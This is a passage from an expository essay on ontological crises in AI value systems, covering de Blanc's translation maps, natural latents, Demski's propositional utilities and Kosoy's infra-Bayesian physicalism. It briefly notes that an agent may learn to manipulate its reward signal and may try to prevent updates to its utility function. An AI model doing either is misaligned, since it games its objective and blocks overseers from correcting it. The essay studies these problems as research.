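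The effects are usually local. Thinking of leftists gives her no reason to reconsider how many white rhinos are left in the wild. Pettigrew suggests people typically give up an old probability when they realize they would have arrived at a different one if they had known of the new possibility from the beginning. He offers this as a description, and doesn't think rationality requires them to give up their old probabilities at any particular point.

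Pettigrew discusses only beliefs, but asking the same question about desirabilities also gives sensible answers. If both swimmers had known of rip currents all along, the one who averaged her experience of a hundred days would still have arrived at about 6, and the one who imagined a calm sea would have arrived at 5. This works only if they remember how they came to value swimming as they do, which many people would not.

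## Whether propositional utility survives a replaced model of the world

In the cases of awareness growth discussed so far, people kept their old propositions and only had to decide what probabilities and desirabilities to give them. A swimmer who hears about rip currents, for example, can still think about swimming. But a new theory may not include the things someone valued under the old one.

### A utility function without a domain

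In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on the temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

De Blanc calls a model of this kind an ontology. The utility function assigns a number to each state in O₀, the set of states in the old model. The states of the new model aren't in O₀, so they have no utility, not even zero. The agent now predicts the results of its acts in terms of the new states, so it can't calculate the expected utility of anything. This is a serious problem for reductive utility, because it is defined on physical configurations of the universe, and a new physics replaces them.

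One way to avoid the problem is to define utility by what the agent perceives, as the original AIXI does with its reward signal. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent want it to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

*Model-based Utility Functions* suggests specifying the valued objects so that the agent can find them in whatever model it learns. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that mistakes in the model then cause mistakes in the utility function, so the agent should update both as it learns. However, an agent that maximizes its current utility function may try to prevent the updates. And if the specification mentions atoms, it may not match anything in a quantum model, so we still need a translation.

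### De Blanc's maps

De Blanc considers models with finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent makes an observation that depends on the new state. Both models have the same possible acts and observations.

He translates with a map φ, which assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old ones. The utility of a new state *s* is then

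U₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) U₀(*t*),

where the sum is over all old states *t*. To choose φ, he also looks for a map in the opposite direction, and requires the two models to simulate each other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an act there and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts. The same should hold if we start from the old model. Translated states should also lead to similar observations.

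De Blanc measures the mismatch between two predictions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a model gives the outcomes probabilities P(*x*) and the translation gives them Q(*x*), the divergence is

Σ P(*x*) ln(P(*x*) / Q(*x*)),

which is zero when they agree. He adds up the mismatches and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then discovers that there are five. De Blanc's program found several local optima, and he reports the best result of ten runs. That result maps the ends to the ends and divides the new middle square about equally between the two old inner squares. The right end still has utility 1 and the other squares 0, as we would expect. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. The middle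 square, however, comes back as itself only about 28% of the time.

### Two kinds of metal become three

The method is less successful in this invented example. A machine collects gold. In its old model, every metal bar is either gold, which always passes a certain test, or brass, which never does. Gold has utility 1 and brass 0. Its new model has no gold or brass, only metals X, Y and Z. X never passes the test, Y passes half the time, and Z always passes. The only act in either model is to test the bar again, which doesn't change what it is made of.

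The best translation maps X to brass and Z to gold. Let *p* be the probability with which it maps Y to gold, so that Y has utility *p*. If we only had to match the test results, *p* would be ½.

But the models also have to simulate each other. Suppose the reverse map sends brass to Y with probability *a* and otherwise to X, and sends gold to Y with probability *b* and otherwise to Z. If we translate a bar of Y into the old model and back, it comes out as Y with probability (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*. The total mismatch is

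−ln[(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)((1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*)] − ln[(1 − *ap*)(1 − *b*(1 − *p*))] − ½ ln[4*p*(1 − *p*)] − ln[(1 − *a*/2)(1 − *b*/2)].

The first two terms measure how well the models simulate each other, and the last two compare the test results.

With *p* = ½, the lowest total we can get is 2.48, at *a* = *b* = 0.21. Setting *p* = 0.21, *a* = 0.40 and *b* = 0 lowers the total to 2.18, because Y is easier to recover if it mostly shares an old state with X alone. By symmetry, *p* = 0.79, *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.40 also gives 2.18.

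There are therefore two equally good translations, one on which Y is worth 0.21 and one on which it is worth 0.79. Suppose the machine can choose between a bar of Y and a gamble, worth 0.5, that gives an even chance of X or Z. It should choose the gamble under the first translation and the bar of Y under the second. De Blanc wants the translation to depend only on the structure of the models, but here the structure gives no reason to prefer either translation.

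The result also depends on how much weight we give each kind of mismatch. Giving the test results more weight would move the utility of Y towards ½, and giving them less would move it towards 0 or 1. The machine's goal doesn't determine the right weights.

A more basic problem is that φ doesn't depend on the utility function. Suppose one collector wants gold because it doesn't tarnish and another because it is rare. De Blanc's method gives Y the same utility for both, although the first collector should check whether Y tarnishes. Knowing an agent's basic desires would help, unless the agent wants gold for its own sake.

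De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. He hoped to start a discussion of the problem, and suggested studying how people reinterpret their values when their view of the world changes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) also uses linear maps to translate between ontologies, but its ontologies belong to different models of human belief.

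### Concepts that are sure to survive

In some cases, we can prove that an old concept has a counterpart in the new model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model has a hidden variable, and the observations are independent once we know its value. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses.

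Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her variable can also be worked out from either observation alone. They call such a variable a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any large enough part of the gas, and once we know it, learning the details of one part doesn't help us predict the details of a distant part.

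The condition is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable. The two are independent given either one, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. The condition is also sufficient because Bob's variable must account for all the information the observations share, which includes Alice's variable if both observations reveal it.

De Blanc's first agent can therefore keep its goal if its classical and quantum models agree about the relevant observations of the gas and the quantum model explains how those observations are connected. The quantum variables then determine the temperature, even if they don't include atoms.

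The machine that collects gold has no such guarantee. Its old model predicts that two tests of the same bar always agree, while its new model predicts that two tests of a bar of Y disagree half the time. Wentworth and Lorell require the models to agree only about the chosen observations, but people often replace a theory because its predictions were wrong. Natural latents also don't always exist, though the theorems still hold approximately for variables that nearly meet the conditions. Even when the theorems apply, they show only that the new model can express the old concept, not that the agent should still care about it.

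### Tables and quarks

Demski thinks the problem is easier if we don't start from physics. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, he argues that tables and chairs have the same status as quarks, because an agent infers all of them from its experience. If the agent's preferences are about the temperature of a room, "the room is warm" stays in its algebra when it adopts a new theory of matter. The new theory adds propositions about quantum states, and the agent has to work out how they relate to warmth.

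In the metal example, the machine would keep the proposition "this bar is gold" and add "this bar is Y". If gold is still worth 1 and brass 0, and every bar is one or the other, Jeffrey's rule gives

U(Y) = P(gold | Y) × 1 + P(brass | Y) × 0 = P(gold | Y).

This conditional probability has the same role as de Blanc's *p*. Jeffrey's theory has the advantage that the machine can estimate this probability from everything it knows about gold, not just from how well the two models fit together. But the theory doesn't determine what the estimate should be.

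The machine may also conclude from the new theory that there is no such thing as gold. "This bar is gold" then has probability zero, so in Bolker's version of decision theory it drops out of the ranking. If gold was all the machine wanted, it will be indifferent between all the bars that remain. Propositions about tables, people and temperature will probably survive any new physics, and this is the best argument for Demski's view. But they survive because the new theory still gives them a nonzero probability, which attaching utilities to propositions doesn't guarantee.

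In her review of Demski's post, Kosoy agrees that the problem is real and that it seems more natural to define preferences in terms of things like human welfare than quantum fields. But she thinks Jeffrey and Bolker's theory offers at best "some hint of a solution". A complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent constructs its propositions, explain how their desirabilities change in response to observations, and include proofs that an agent who follows the theory does well in some sense. Demski hopes that logical induction can provide all this, but Kosoy thinks he hasn't shown that it can.

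The objection seems right. "The room is warm" is an English sentence, and an agent that learns its own concepts needs a way to tell which of its new propositions, if any, means the same thing.

Before writing the review, Kosoy had suggested to Demski that someone who cares about people has a model of what a person is, with many adjustable parameters, and cares about whatever fits it. Demski doubted that a single model could capture how people switch between different ways of describing what matters, such as an economist's and a hippie's, and thought that reconciling these takes philosophical work that may never be finished. Kosoy replied that one should not expect any mathematical principle of rationality to reconcile them, and that an AI system would have to learn how people's preferences change.

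### Utilities of computations

Kosoy also thinks we can solve the problem without giving up utility functions. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel let each hypothesis about the universe have its own set of physical states, but attach utility to which computer programs the universe runs and what they output. The set of programs is the same for every hypothesis, so the utility function keeps its domain when a new physical theory changes the set of states.

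They considered requiring each hypothesis to include a map from its physical states to the things the agent values. They rejected this because the map could make a hypothesis much more complicated and would make some absurd hypotheses look simple, such as "if all the paperclips are red, a constant of nature doubles". De Blanc calculates his map from the two models instead of taking it from a hypothesis, so this objection applies less directly to his method.

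Kosoy and Appel decide whether the universe runs a program by asking whether the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. Suppose a lamp would be green with probability 0.9 if the output were 0 and 0.2 if it were 1, and would otherwise be red. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for green and 0.1 for red, so the probability that the universe isn't running the program is at most 0.3. If the lamp were always green for one output and always red for the other, the universe would certainly be running the program.

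In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan 2022), Kosoy explains what this means for the values of an agent that wants paperclips. The agent has to choose a model of physics in which it can define paperclips, and then wants the universe to run simulations of that model that contain many of them. The agent doesn't care whether the paperclips are made of metal or exist only in a computer. Kosoy thinks one can find this either objectionable or liberating.

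This is a considerable change of goal for someone who wants real gold. The choice of model also may not avoid the original problem. If the machine defines gold by its old theory, and real metal doesn't behave as that theory predicts, the only places in the universe where the relevant program runs may be computers that simulate the old theory.

### The monotonicity principle

In the original version of the theory, an agent can never prefer that the universe run fewer programs. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. It holds because an infra-Bayesian agent judges each act by the worst expected utility across the set of probability distributions that represents its uncertainty, and because it can never be sure that a program isn't running. A more detailed description of the universe might reveal processes that run it. If the agent wanted to prevent a program from running, the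 worst case would always be that the program was running anyway, so nothing it did would help.

One strange consequence, which Filan pointed out to Kosoy, is that the agent can't welcome a program that is a happy person and regret one that is someone who wishes they didn't exist. Another is that, for a selfish agent, death is always the worst possible outcome and making more copies of itself never does any harm.

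Kosoy and Appel suggest four possible responses, starting with the one they find most plausible:

- People aren't perfect physicalists, so we need a different theory for agents like us.
- There is something wrong with the formalism.
- No agent can be certain that death is the end, so an agent that seems to prefer death may really be hoping for an afterlife.
- We should accept the consequences.

They also mentioned an easy way to avoid the principle, which is to consider only the possibilities in which as few programs as possible are running. They expected this to interfere with learning, because making a hypothesis more precise would no longer always make the agent's conclusions more precise.

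*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, published in April 2025, develops this idea using mathematics by Kosoy. An agent can now be confident that a program isn't running, so it can want to prevent someone's suffering. But the expected drawback remains, because ruling out one possibility can introduce another that the agent had excluded. Suppose a program can output only 1 or 2, and there is only one possible physical state. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program isn't running. If it then becomes certain that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running.

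The post describes the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. Nobody has yet proved suitable bounds on how much worse such an agent does than one that knew from the start which hypothesis was true. Kosoy's theory is much more explicit than Demski's about what has utility when physics changes, but it doesn't yet have the kind of guarantee she asked him for.
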